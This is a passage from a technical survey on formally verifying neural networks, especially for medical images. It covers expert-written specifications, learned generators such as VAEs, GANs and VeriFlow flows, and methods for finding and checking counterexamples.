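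This independence makes verification harder because the verifier has to analyse both networks, starting from the pixels. The specified set also includes every meaningless image that the specification network wrongly classifies as a stop sign. Xie and colleagues tested their approach on traffic-sign and handwritten-digit images, which are much smaller than chest films.

### From a sentence to a query

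Labelling thousands of images takes an expert a long time. In *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026), the expert instead writes one sentence, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." Existing programs then turn the sentence into an ordinary verification query for one image.

Suppose a radiologist has a film of a patient with a collapsed lung and a pacemaker. She types, "The network should still report the collapsed lung if the pacemaker is not clear."

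1. **Parsing.** A large language model picks out the object, "pacemaker", and chooses one of nine actions, such as removing the object, rotating it or changing its brightness. Its instructions include an example in which "not clear" means adding noise, so it would probably choose that.
2. **Detection.** A second program, which finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the pacemaker. Let's say the box is 120 by 120 pixels.
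3. **Approval.** The radiologist looks at the box on the film. If she rejects it, the procedure stops and returns "unknown".
4. **Verification.** Each of the 14,400 pixels in the box may change by up to, say, 0.02, while all other pixels stay the same. The verifier tries to prove that the network's answer doesn't change.

The last step is a local robustness check restricted to part of the image, so existing verifiers can handle it. But the query differs from the sentence. The radiologist wanted the network to keep reporting the collapsed lung, whereas the query only requires the answer to stay the same, so somebody must first check that the original answer was right. (The bird classifier that Elboher and colleagues used is right about 75% of the time.)

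The limit of 0.02 doesn't come from the sentence either. The language model returns only an object and an action, so someone else has to choose the strength of the noise, and that choice may well determine the verifier's result. In Elboher and colleagues' algorithm, the user approves the box but not the action. If the language model returned "remove" by mistake, the radiologist could approve a correct box without noticing the error. The verifier would then check films with a blanked-out patch, which no X-ray machine would record.

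Elboher and colleagues tested the first two steps on photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of credit applications. Parsing was correct in 85 to 100% of cases, depending on the language model, its instructions and the data. The range for the bird photographs alone was 85 to 98%.

Finding the right region was much harder. The detection program's best single setting found it in 55% of the bird photographs, and the worst in 23%. At least one of the four settings found it in 83%, but a user would have to look at up to four boxes to pick the right one. None of the images were medical, and success rates may differ on radiographs, where organs overlap and edges are faint.

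Even a perfect detector would not be enough for the heart-border property. The border is a curve, and a box around it would include most of the heart. More importantly, the method changes a region of one known film, while the heart-border property concerns every film on which the border is missing. Elboher and colleagues consider only single images because the detection program needs a concrete image in which to find the object named in the sentence.

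### Concepts learned from captions

A vision-language model may already contain a usable version of many concepts. Developers train such a model on captioned pictures so that it assigns similar lists of numbers to matching pictures and texts. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use one such model, CLIP, to check whether an image classifier gives its answers for sensible reasons. They require, for example, that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears".

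To represent "wheels", they feed CLIP several captions that mention wheels and average the resulting lists into a single list q. They also train a formula, z = Mw + d, that converts the classifier's 512 late activations w into a list z of the kind CLIP would produce for the same picture. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between z and q:

(z · q) / (‖z‖ ‖q‖)

Here z · q means multiplying z and q entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. When the verifier compares two concepts, ‖z‖ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a linear inequality in the activations. The classifier's final layer is also linear, so a solver can decide each property in a few seconds.

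Like Cheng and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues specified the set as a box around the activations of known images. They first used all the images that the classifier labels as trucks, then only those it labels correctly, and finally smaller groups with similar neural activation patterns. They measured by how much each property could fail within a box. For example, if "wheels" scores 0.4 and "ears" scores 0.5 at the worst point in the box, the violation is 0.1.

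Smaller boxes gave smaller violations. Three of the 21 smallest boxes had no violations, but each of those contained only one input. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

They also stress that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept scores. In one test, CLIP correctly recognised a plane from the picture, but the converted activations suggested a ship. As with the characteriser, the scores depend on the activations of the network under test. If the earlier layers give a car the activations of a truck, the network will answer "truck" and "wheels" will probably still outscore "ears", so the property holds even though the answer is wrong.

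This kind of error seems to be common. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, studied a similar classifier and attributed about 40% of its ordinary misclassifications to the layers before the final one, compared with 90% for images that an attacker had altered. They also tested a runtime check that compares each new image's concept scores with the typical scores for right and wrong answers. The check detected errors with about 80% accuracy. If that rate applied equally to right and wrong answers, and the classifier were wrong 3% of the time, about eight in nine warnings would be false alarms.

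Mangal and colleagues advise against verifying any concept that the vision-language model represents poorly, so for chest films the model would first have to represent radiological concepts reliably. Checking whether it does so for "visible heart border" would require films that radiologists have labelled, so the method would reduce the labelling but not eliminate it.

A verifier can use concepts more easily once they are written in words. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) is about models that write radiology reports. A language model turns clinical guidelines into logical rules, which clinicians then correct. A solver uses the rules to check whether the diagnosis in a report follows from its findings. This catches faulty reasoning, but a report that wrongly describes the heart border as clear can still pass if its conclusion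 follows from that description.

### Limits from tests of human perception

Experts can also help decide how much an image may change before the right answer becomes uncertain. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change that doesn't affect people's judgement shouldn't affect a network's either. They measured people's judgement with about 2,000 crowd workers, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. Each picture had been altered in one of eight ways, including blur, noise and simulated frost.

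The same change can have opposite effects on different pictures. More brightness makes a dark picture clearer but washes out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore use an established measure of image quality to score the visible damage to each picture from 0 to 1. They then sort the pictures by score and find the score at which people's accuracy drops significantly. This score was 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for blur, but only 0.48 for random shifts in colour.

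The network passes if its accuracy doesn't drop for changes up to that point. Hu and colleagues test this on a random sample of altered pictures, so a pass is statistical evidence, not a proof. None of the 13 networks they tested passed with 95% confidence, though noise lowered the accuracy of one, ResNet50, by only about half a percentage point. The test is strict enough that a network whose accuracy didn't drop at all would pass at most about one time in twenty.

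A verifier can't easily use the damage score because it is a complicated function of the pixels. But for a given scan, an engineer could work out which strengths of blur or brightness keep the score below the limit. The verifier could then cover that range with the extra layer described for physical changes.

The limits for cars don't apply to radiographs, and Hu and colleagues say that each task and type of image needs its own experiment. For a collapsed lung, the participants would have to be radiologists looking for the edge of the lung, which may become invisible long before the radiograph stops looking like a chest. They would also need more than 200 milliseconds to view each image.

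With few radiologists, the noise limit could be too high. Suppose they are right on 95% of the original films but only 85% of films with a certain amount of noise. With 20 readings at that noise level, a standard test would miss the drop about 65% of the time. The network would then have to give the right answer on films that the radiologists can't read reliably.

### Where an expert's mistake enters

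The methods ask for different kinds of work, and a mistake affects the result in different ways.

| Method | What the expert provides | What the result covers | Example of a mistake and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteriser | A label for each training image | All images that get a yes and stay within the activation limits | Labelling blurred borders as visible removes similar films from the proof |
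| Sentence and region | A sentence and approval of a box | Changes inside the box on one image | Approving the wrong box gives a proof about another part of the film |
| Vision-language concepts | Concepts and the comparisons that should hold | Activations in a box around known images | Choosing an irrelevant concept gives a proof that says little about the diagnosis |
| Perception tests | Answers about altered images | A sample of changes up to the limit | Overlooking a finding on noisy films can set the limit too low, so the test omits readable films |

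Labelling errors that make the specified set too small are harder to notice than those that make it too large. If a radiologist wrongly labels many clear heart borders as missing, the set becomes too large and the verifier may fail to prove the property, which gives the developers a reason to look for the cause. If she labels missing borders as visible, the set becomes too small and the property becomes easier to prove, so nothing prompts them to check the labels. A second radiologist checking the heart-border characteriser should therefore start with the films it classified as having a visible border.

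## Can a simulator or a learned generative model stand in for the missing generator?

A generator is a function g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. With a generator, a user doesn't need to describe valid images by their pixels. The verifier checks f(g(z)) for every z in a simple set Z, such as a box, and the specified set S is all the images g produces from Z. The extra layer used for beam hardening and blur was a small generator, but it could only alter one known scan, while a simulator or a learned generative model can produce scans of patients who don't exist.

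The two-pixel camera with the blurry lens, whose pixels never differ by more than 0.1, could have this generator:

g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂)

Here z₁ is the average brightness, from 0.05 to 0.95, and z₂ runs from −0.05 to 0.05. The contrast is 2|z₂|, which is at most 0.1, so a verifier can prove the limit of 0.15. It can't return an invalid image such as (1, 0), because g never produces it.

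But g never produces (0, 0) either, even though a completely black image is valid. It covers about 95% of the valid images and misses the darkest and brightest ones. As with the proof on the small square, a network could still violate the limit on the images g misses.

### Putting a simulator inside the proof

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed to include a driving simulator in the verification problem. The simulator's settings s list the pedestrians, their positions, the weather and so on, and g(s) is the resulting camera image. The property to prove is

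for every setting s, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds

where Φ is a condition on both the settings and the network's output. Because s contains the pedestrians' positions, Φ can require the car to avoid them. This solves the problem that no rule computes the right answer from the pixels. The simulator starts with the answer and draws the picture afterwards. A medical simulator that inserts a lesion would likewise supply the correct diagnosis with every image.

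Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest dividing the network into a perception part, p, and a decision part. The perception part has to recover the relevant settings from the image with an error of at most ε:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every setting s

The decision part then works with a short list of settings, so it is much easier to verify. If traffic rules differ between countries, engineers can verify a new decision part without repeating the proof about perception.

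In their simple demonstration, a script draws obstacles as single white pixels on a black image, and the network should answer "change direction" if any obstacle is in the lower half. The script can draw every pattern of black and white pixels, so they only had to require each pixel to be 0 or 1 and didn't need to translate the script into logic. They state in the abstract that they verified the network, but they leave the results to a later version of the paper. They also leave open how to translate a realistic simulator into a form that a verifier can use.

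### Which medical simulators could a verifier handle?

Some parts of medical imaging are simple enough. In an idealised X-ray image with a single photon energy and no scattered photons, the logarithm of the measured signal gives the total attenuation along each ray. Adding a lesion to a known film then changes it to

x = c + a·t

where c is the original film, t is the thickness of the lesion along each ray, and a is how much more strongly the lesion absorbs X-rays than the tissue it replaces. For a spherical lesion 10 mm across, t is 10 mm at the centre and about 8.7 mm halfway to the edge. This is a star set with one weight, so ordinary verifiers can process it. The user can require the network to report the lesion for every a above the level at which radiologists can see it. Moving or enlarging the lesion changes the image along a curve, which needs the same cutting into short pieces as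 patient motion.

More realistic simulators are much harder to include. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed VICTRE, a set of programs for simulated trials of breast imaging. The programs build a random digital breast, compress it, insert a lesion and follow simulated X-ray photons through the tissue to a detector. M-SYNTH is a collection of synthetic mammograms made with VICTRE that vary in breast density, radiation dose and lesion properties.

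Each simulated photon may be absorbed or scattered, depending on random numbers and on what it meets along the way. A verifier would have to follow every possible outcome for an enormous number of photons, so such a simulator can only be used for testing. It is very useful for that because the tester knows where each lesion is and can change the dose while keeping the breast the same. An engineer could simplify the simulator for a proof, for example by calculating the average image and adding a range for the noise, but would then have to bound the error this introduces.

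Even if a verifier could process the whole simulator, the simulator wouldn't be an explicit generator in our sense. The valid inputs of a mammography network are real mammograms. If the simulator's developers haven't modelled breast implants or surgical scars, a proof about the simulator's outputs doesn't cover patients who have them.

### Replacing a simulator with a small network

Another way to simplify a simulator is to train a neural network to imitate it. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, did this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They collected 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, converted them to black and white, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. They then trained a *decoder*, a network that takes the car's distance d from the line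 and its angle θ to the line and produces such an image.

The verifier had to prove that the estimated distance was within 0.25 metres of d for every image the decoder could generate. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into a 20-by-20 grid and ran the SMT solver dReal on each cell. It proved the property for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and returned no answer for the other 126. The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells processed at once.

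A counterexample here is easy to interpret because it gives a distance and an angle that an engineer can recreate in the simulator. Most of the failures were close to the line at negative angles or about three metres away at positive angles.

The property holds for the decoder's images, which may differ from the simulator's. If the decoder draws the line 10 cm too far away, a network that reads the image correctly will appear to be off by 10 cm, while one that underestimates the distance by 10 cm will appear to be correct. Serrano and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.82 between the original images and the decoder's versions, on a scale where identical images score 1.

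A second experiment put gaps of varying width in the line and gave the decoder a third input number, which it learned to use for the gap. The experiment also doubled the permitted error to 0.5 metres and used a different estimation network. Of the 242 cells, 89 had a proof and 88 had a counterexample. If the verifier needs a grid, the number of cells grows quickly with each added number. With 20 intervals in each direction, two numbers give 400 cells and ten give about 10 trillion.

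### Learning a generator from images alone

Serrano and colleagues knew the distance and angle for every training image. Nobody has a complete list of such settings for chest films, so a generative model has to learn its own. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) does this with two networks. The encoder compresses each training image into a few numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution, so that the decoder can turn random numbers drawn from that distribution into new images. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator produces images from random numbers, and a second network learns to distinguish these images from real ones. In both cases, the space of possible inputs z to the decoder or generator is called the *latent space*.

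Toledo and colleagues placed such models in front of two networks. The first classifies FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. They checked 20 properties, such as "if the top answer is sneaker, then sandal scores higher than shirt", using four search tools and three verifiers. Each tool ran five times on each property, for 100 runs per tool. The decoder had only two latent inputs and one hidden layer of 24 neurons so that every verifier could process it.

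Without the decoder, the verifiers proved nothing, and the counterexamples looked like noise or blocks of grey. With the decoder, the verifier nnenum completed 25 proofs, and many counterexamples looked like boots, trousers or sandals. The search tool PGD, which follows the network's gradient towards a violation, found counterexamples in 71 runs with the decoder and 85 without it.

Toledo and colleagues measured how realistic the counterexamples were by reconstructing each one with a larger VAE and comparing the result with the original. The median similarity rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6. However, the decoder's counterexamples tended to score higher than real test pictures. They can't be more valid than real photographs of clothes, so the score must partly depend on how easily a VAE can reproduce an image.

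The results also depended heavily on the generator. In another test with 90 decoders, the tool found counterexamples in between 866 and 1,306 of 1,500 runs, depending on how many latent dimensions the decoders had. With one of the decoders, widening the latent box from 0.25 to 1.25 standard deviations raised the number from 25 to 95. The classifier and the properties were the same throughout. A small decoder may yield no counterexample because it can't generate the images on which the classifier fails.

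The second network was DroNet, which steers a drone from images of 200 by 200 pixels and has over 475,000 neurons. Toledo and colleagues used only PGD here because the verifiers could not handle a network this large. Without a generative model, PGD found violations of all ten properties in every run, but the images always looked like noise. With a VAE it found 28 violations of six properties, and with a GAN it found nine violations of two properties. The GAN's images were sharper than the VAE's but had fewer recognisable road features.

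A box in latent space can contain a much smaller share of the distribution than the figure for a single latent number suggests. Toledo and colleagues write that a radius of five standard deviations corresponds to 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for one latent number, and their DroNet models have 512. A box extending five standard deviations along every axis still contains about 99.97% of random draws, but one extending three contains only about 25%. A ball with a radius of five standard deviations contains practically none, because the typical distance from the centre is about 22.6. All these percentages refer to the model's own draws, and the share of real images could be quite different.

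### Avoiding the decoder

A decoder that draws detailed images is itself a large network, and the verifier has to analyse it together with the network under test. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, avoid most of this work. (LVM stands for latent-variable model, a family that includes VAEs and GANs.)

They divide the network under test into its early layers, which turn an image into features, and its final layers, which turn features into an answer. After the early layers they attach a small *encoding head* e, which converts the features into latent numbers. They design e to be invertible, so e⁻¹ converts latent numbers back into features. If h stands for the final layers, the verifier only has to analyse

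h(e⁻¹(z)) for every z in Z

A decoder is still needed for training and for showing counterexamples to people, but it can be any size because it isn't part of the proof.

Their main experiments use a line in latent space between the codes of two related images, such as the same object seen from two angles. For example, they took 100 pairs of face photographs in which the head was flipped, and tried to prove that a gender classifier gave the same answer everywhere on the line. The table compares their method with the usual method of going through a decoder and the whole classifier.

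| Route | Activations to analyse | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole network | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and whole network | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18-type decoder and whole network | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | No proofs |
| Encoding head, 32 latent numbers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
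| Encoding head, 192 latent numbers | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Encoding head, 392 latent numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The shorter route also worked for ResNet18 classifiers of traffic signs and of three-dimensional objects, with 94 to 96 proofs out of 100 for similar questions about signs and 92 to 94 for objects. But it checks features, some of which may not come from any image, whereas the ordinary route checks images that the decoder draws. With 32 latent numbers, the proof covers almost none of the classifier. Including more layers in the proof raised the number of counterexamples from 1 to 12 and then lowered it to 9, so the number of proofs depends partly on where the user divides the network.

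When the decoder turned the counterexamples into pictures, only 34% of the face pictures made the whole network fail, compared with 85% of the traffic sign pictures. A short search near each picture that didn't raised these rates to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs.

Hanspal and Lomuscio also measured how far the codes of real intermediate views lay from the line. Most were fairly close, but the proof covers only codes exactly on the line. Thicker sets were much harder to verify. When every latent number could vary within a radius of 0.01, Hanspal and Lomuscio obtained proofs for fewer than 10% of the images.

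### VeriFlow: choosing the most probable images

VAEs and GANs don't show which images are most probable under the model. Points near the centre of the latent space are common draws, but the decoder may map a common region to many different images or a rare region to only a few. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) introduces a generator that avoids this problem, so a user can ask for a proof about, say, the most probable 95% of the distribution.

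VeriFlow is a *flow*, an invertible network F with as many latent numbers as pixels. Every image x comes from exactly one z, which F⁻¹ can compute. If p_B is the probability density in the latent space, the density of an image is

p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|

J(x) is the Jacobian of F⁻¹, the matrix of rates at which each latent number changes with each pixel. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which F⁻¹ scales a small volume around x.

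In most flows this factor varies. Suppose a one-dimensional flow F leaves latent numbers below 1 unchanged and shrinks the spacing between those above 1 to a tenth. If the latent density falls as e^(−z), the output from z = 1.1 is about eight times as dense as the output from z = 0.9, even though z = 1.1 has a lower latent density. The most probable outputs here therefore don't come from the most probable latent numbers.

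VeriFlow keeps the factor constant, so one image has a higher density than another exactly when its latent point does. F therefore maps the densest region of the latent space onto the densest region of images. Because F is invertible, both regions contain the same probability q.

The main building block is the *additive coupling layer*. It splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part u unchanged, and adds to the second part v a function of the first:

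(u, v) becomes (u, v + m(u))

The inverse layer undoes this by subtracting m(u). The layer doesn't change volumes, so the determinant is 1. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise linear, so verifiers can process it. VeriFlow combines such layers with invertible weighted sums, which scale volumes by the same factor everywhere.

The remaining choice is the latent distribution. The Laplace distribution for d latent numbers has the density

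p_B(z) = 2^(−d) · e^(−(|z₁| + … + |z_d|))

The sum in the exponent is the *L1 norm* of z. The density depends only on this norm and falls as it grows, so the region of highest density is an L1 ball, the set of all z whose L1 norm is at most some radius r. The ball has flat sides, so linear inequalities can describe it exactly. They can't do this for the round ball that an ordinary normal distribution would give.

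In two dimensions the L1 ball is a diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ r. The norm has the density s·e^(−s), since each absolute value has the density e^(−s) and there are more ways to reach a larger sum. Adding this up from 0 to r gives

P(norm at most r) = 1 − (1 + r)e^(−r)

For q = 0.95, r is about 4.74. Suppose the flow is F(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + ReLU(z₁)) and the user wants to prove that the second output never exceeds 5 in this region. That output is largest when z₁ and z₂ are both positive, where it equals their sum, which is at most 4.74. The property therefore holds for a region with 95% of the model's probability. A verifier that replaced the diamond with the surrounding square would get a bound of 9.48, which is too loose to prove the property.

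In many dimensions, the points of highest density are not typical samples. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 latent numbers. Their L1 norm averages 784, and the ball with 95% probability has a radius of about 831. The ball includes the centre, where the density is highest, although random draws almost never land near it. It also includes points where one latent number is 830 and the rest are zero, although fewer than 4% of draws have any number above 10 in magnitude. A proof over the ball covers these extreme images too, but a counterexample may look unlike anything the model would normally produce.

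### What VeriFlow has verified

In the 2024 experiments, Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels, trained a separate flow for each digit and checked whether a small classifier was always confident when it answered 7 or 8. Without a flow, the counterexamples Marabou found were noise. When the researchers restricted the search to the densest 1% of the flow's distribution, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8.

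The scaling tests used only part of this 1% region because the bound-propagation tool ERAN can't start from an L1 ball. ERAN and Marabou both finished within seconds, even for classifiers with 15 layers. Marabou had much more trouble when the set of latent points was enlarged, and reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

In the version presented at AAAI 2026, Abu Zaid and colleagues used full-size images of the digit 0, at 28 by 28 pixels. They checked whether a two-layer classifier with 91% accuracy gives the same answer when each pixel of any image in the region changes by up to ε. Marabou proved this for ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, in a single run of 3.7 seconds. Checking images one at a time took longer than that beyond about 170 images with Marabou or 160 with α,β-CROWN. At ε = 0.1, Marabou found a counterexample.

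However, Marabou behaved erratically when combining several networks. The researchers therefore replaced the intended region with a small box containing less than 1% of it, and they acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic. The flow also used a lognormal distribution for the L1 norm instead of the Laplace distribution. The experiment shows that a verifier can process a flow and a classifier together, but not that it can verify the most probable 95% of handwritten zeros.

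They also tested how well the flows had learned the digits by converting real images into latent points. The L1 norms of these points closely matched the intended distribution. For the digit 0, the two cumulative distributions never differed by as much as four percentage points. However, the directions of the points did not match. The model assumes that each latent coordinate is positive and negative equally often, but this held for only about half of the coordinates, and the points completely failed a second test of direction.

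Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the learned regions cover the true high-density regions well but probably include other images too. The second claim is convincing. The first is less well supported, because matching norms show only that each region contains about the right share of real digits. They don't show whether these are the most probable digits or which kinds of digit are missing.

### From digits to patients

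None of these experiments used medical images. In every case, the verifier proves that

f(g(z)) meets the postcondition for every z in Z

This result applies to the images that g produces, but a hospital submits images that come from patients. Extending the result to those images requires evidence that g's images include the valid ones, which a proof about f and g can't provide.

Rare conditions are the most obvious gap. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. A random sample of 300 patients has a 55% chance of including no one with the condition, and a sample of 30, the number of cases behind Stuart and Duggirala's kidney network, has a 94% chance. A model trained without any horseshoe kidneys is unlikely to generate one. If the training set contains one or two, the model may assign them low density. Restricting inputs to the highest-density region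 containing 95% of the model's probability will then probably exclude them, as it tends to exclude other unusual patients.

Generative models also produce unrealistic anatomy. A decoder is continuous, so a small change in z produces a small change in the image. Suppose one latent point gives a scan with two kidneys and another gives a scan with one. Along any path between them, the second kidney has to shrink or fade away, and some of the scans may resemble no real patient. For a proof this is mainly a nuisance, because the network may fail on a half-faded kidney and block a proof that would hold for real ones. The postcondition is also unclear, because nobody can say how much of such a kidney the network should mark. Separate models for patients with one kidney and patients with two would avoid this particular path, much as VeriFlow uses a separate flow for each digit.

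Decoders with few latent numbers have a more basic problem. If z has two numbers, the decoder's images form a two-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension per pixel, and the noise in a real scan is enough to move it off that surface. S may therefore contain no real scan, even if every scan has a close match in it.

Flows don't have this problem, because every image has a latent point, but they need as many latent numbers as pixels. A radiograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would need about a million, compared with 784 in the largest of the VeriFlow verification experiments. If the flow used full tables of weights, each would have about a trillion entries. Abu Zaid and colleagues avoid this by reusing weights across the image, but the verifier must still handle about a million inputs.

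### Can anyone show that a generator covers the valid images?

Defenders of learned generators don't usually claim that they cover every valid input. Serrano and colleagues describe their result as correctness "modulo" the decoder, and point out that their decoder filled in views between the camera angles in its training data, which testing on those data could not have checked. Hanspal and Lomuscio recommend latent sets for changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as a new viewpoint, and add that no amount of sampling could replace a proof about a latent set because it contains infinitely many variations. These are good reasons to prefer a proof to a test on the same generated images, but they don't show that either result holds for real patients.

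Coverage conditions come closer to doing so. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite work by Wong and Kolter, who derived conditions under which a ball in the latent space of a well-trained conditional VAE must contain enough of the real variations of an image. A condition of this kind can take the following form:

for every real variation x′ of the image, some z in Z gives ‖g(z) − x′‖ ≤ δ

If every real variation lies within δ of a generated image, the user can enlarge S by adding every image within δ of a generated one. A proof over the enlarged set then covers all the real variations. VeriFlow's robustness property already has this structure, with ε in place of δ.

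Someone still has to show that the model is trained well enough and find δ, which requires real scans. The conditions concern variations of a given image, such as the same scene in different light, so they don't automatically extend to new patients. δ also has to be small. If a decoder blurs fine detail, its largest error may be at the edge of a lesion. With δ = 0.1, the enlarged set around a healthy scan would include the faint lesion from earlier, which brightens a patch by 0.02, so the correct answer would no longer be the same for every image in the set.

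Flows can be checked more directly because F⁻¹ gives the latent point of any real scan. A hospital can compute the L1 norms of the latent points for a few hundred scans held out from training and choose r so that 95% of them are at most r. Abu Zaid and colleagues propose this kind of calibration for cases where the model's own probabilities are inaccurate. A runtime monitor could compute the same norm for each new scan and reject the scan if the norm exceeds r. A poor flow would make the proof harder or cause the monitor to reject more scans, but a successful proof would still hold for every scan the monitor accepts.

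The 95% is an average over all patients, so the hospital should also calibrate r for each important condition. As with the measurements of cupping, it could set r to the largest norm among 59 randomly chosen scans with a horseshoe kidney. With only 20 such scans, its confidence that r covers at least 95% of future ones would fall from 95% to 64%. If r must be much larger to cover these scans, the region will also include more images that no scanner would record, and the network may violate the property on one of those.

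## How are counterexamples found, and how is their validity checked?

Finding a real fault requires searching a specified set S for an input that violates the property, then checking whether that input is valid, meaning that a user could properly submit it. Programs can now search quickly, even on large networks, but they are much worse at checking validity.

### Climbing towards a violation

Most search programs turn the property into a number that measures how close an input is to violating it. For the two-pixel camera, whose contrast must not exceed 0.15, this number is L(x) = f(x) − 0.15, and any input with L(x) above zero is a violation. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes with each pixel. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which in this form actually climbs, repeats the step

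x ← P(x + s·∇L(x))

where s is a step size and P moves any point outside S to the nearest point in S.

Suppose S is the set of valid images from the camera with the blurry lens, whose pixels never differ by more than 0.1, and the network has the third neuron described earlier, ReLU(x₁ − 0.7), which makes it fail on some bright images. The gradient at (0.5, 0.45) is (1, −1). A step with s = 0.04 leads to (0.54, 0.41), where the contrast is 0.13, so P moves the point back to (0.525, 0.425). The output there is only 0.1, and every further step ends at the same point.

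A second search, starting at (0.75, 0.7), succeeds. The third neuron is now on and the gradient is (2, −1), so the step leads to (0.83, 0.66), which projects to (0.795, 0.695). The output there is 0.195, and the image is a valid counterexample.

About 30% of random starting points in this set lead to a violation, so ten random restarts would all fail about 3% of the time. For a real network, nobody knows the percentage. SoundnessBench showed that even 1,000 restarts can miss a planted violation.

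Projection is easy when S is a box, because the program only has to clip each pixel to its range. When the nearest point in S is hard to compute, the program can subtract a penalty instead and maximise

L(x) − λ·c(x)

where c(x) is the amount by which x breaks the constraint. The weight λ matters. In the original two-neuron network, each extra unit of contrast beyond 0.1 raises L by 1 and the penalty by λ. With λ = 0.5 the search runs off to the invalid image (1, 0), but with λ = 2 it turns back at a contrast of 0.1. A penalty only discourages invalid inputs, so the program still has to check the constraint at the end.

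The same methods work when x is a list of physical strengths or latent numbers instead of pixels. With few inputs, the search can work without gradients. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a search that samples inputs and concentrates on promising regions. It needed 36 samples to find a violation for one ACAS Xu aircraft network and almost 70,000 for another, where 4 of 100 runs found no violation.

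The loss can also refer to expert concepts. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), a position paper, proposes searching for inputs that break a rule about which signs are sufficient for an answer. For a network that reads chest X-rays, such an input could be an X-ray that shows a clear sign of a collapsed lung but that the network reports as normal.

### Rewriting other properties for standard attacks

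Most attack programs can only look for a change that alters a classifier's answer, but many useful properties have a different form. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, give an example for DroNet, the drone network from the previous section, which estimates a steering angle and the probability of a collision. The property requires the steering angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead if the probability of a collision is at most 0.1.

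Their tool, DNNF, first writes down what a violation would be: a collision probability of at most 0.1 together with steering more than 5 degrees to the right, or the same with steering to the left. It treats the two cases as separate problems. For the first, it adds neurons after the network that compute

r = ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − a)

where p is the collision probability and a is the angle to the right. If p = 0.05 and a = 3, then r = 2. If a = 7, then r = 0, because both conditions for a violation hold. (DNNF shifts the 5 very slightly, since an angle of exactly 5 degrees is allowed.) A last layer answers "violation" if r is zero and "no violation" otherwise. The extended network is a classifier, and any attack that changes its answer to "violation" has found a counterexample to the original property.

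DNNF also adds a layer in front that rescales every input to run from 0 to 1. The method can handle any conditions made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", but the tool accepts only a separate range for each input.

Shriver and colleagues compared six search tools with several verifiers, with a one-hour limit per problem. On 100 problems about self-driving networks, the verifiers found 33 violations and the search tools found 82, including all 33 that the verifiers found. The verifiers couldn't process DroNet's structure, while PGD and a similar attack found violations of all ten DroNet properties. A tool that altered inputs at random did best among the search tools on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but found no violations on the self-driving networks, which have 30,000.

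The comparison somewhat favors PGD, because it could restart for the full hour while the other gradient attacks ran once. The verifiers were also older than those that now lead the annual contest. More importantly, the DroNet properties cover the full pixel cube, and Toledo and colleagues found that PGD's counterexamples there look like noise.

### Working backwards from a bad output

Another approach starts with the bad output and works out which inputs could cause it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues) describes INVPROP, a method that computes a set guaranteed to contain all such inputs. If that set contains no valid input, no valid input can cause the bad output.

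Take the half of the two-pixel square where x₁ is larger, so that the original network's output is x₁ − x₂. How small can x₁ be if the contrast exceeds 0.15? Ordinary bound propagation uses only the limits on the inputs and answers 0. INVPROP adds the condition on the output to the quantity it minimises, with a weight γ that cannot be negative:

x₁ + γ(0.15 − (x₁ − x₂))

The bracket is negative for every violation, so the minimum of this expression over the square can't exceed the smallest x₁ among the violations. With γ = 1, x₁ cancels and the expression becomes 0.15 + x₂, which is at least 0.15, so every violation in this half has x₁ of at least 0.15. The program finds a good γ by gradient ascent and repeats the calculation in other directions. Each calculation gives a straight boundary with all the violations on one side. In deeper networks, the program also uses the condition on the output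 to narrow the range of each neuron in the middle layers. It goes over the layers repeatedly because narrowing the ranges in one layer helps narrow those in the others.

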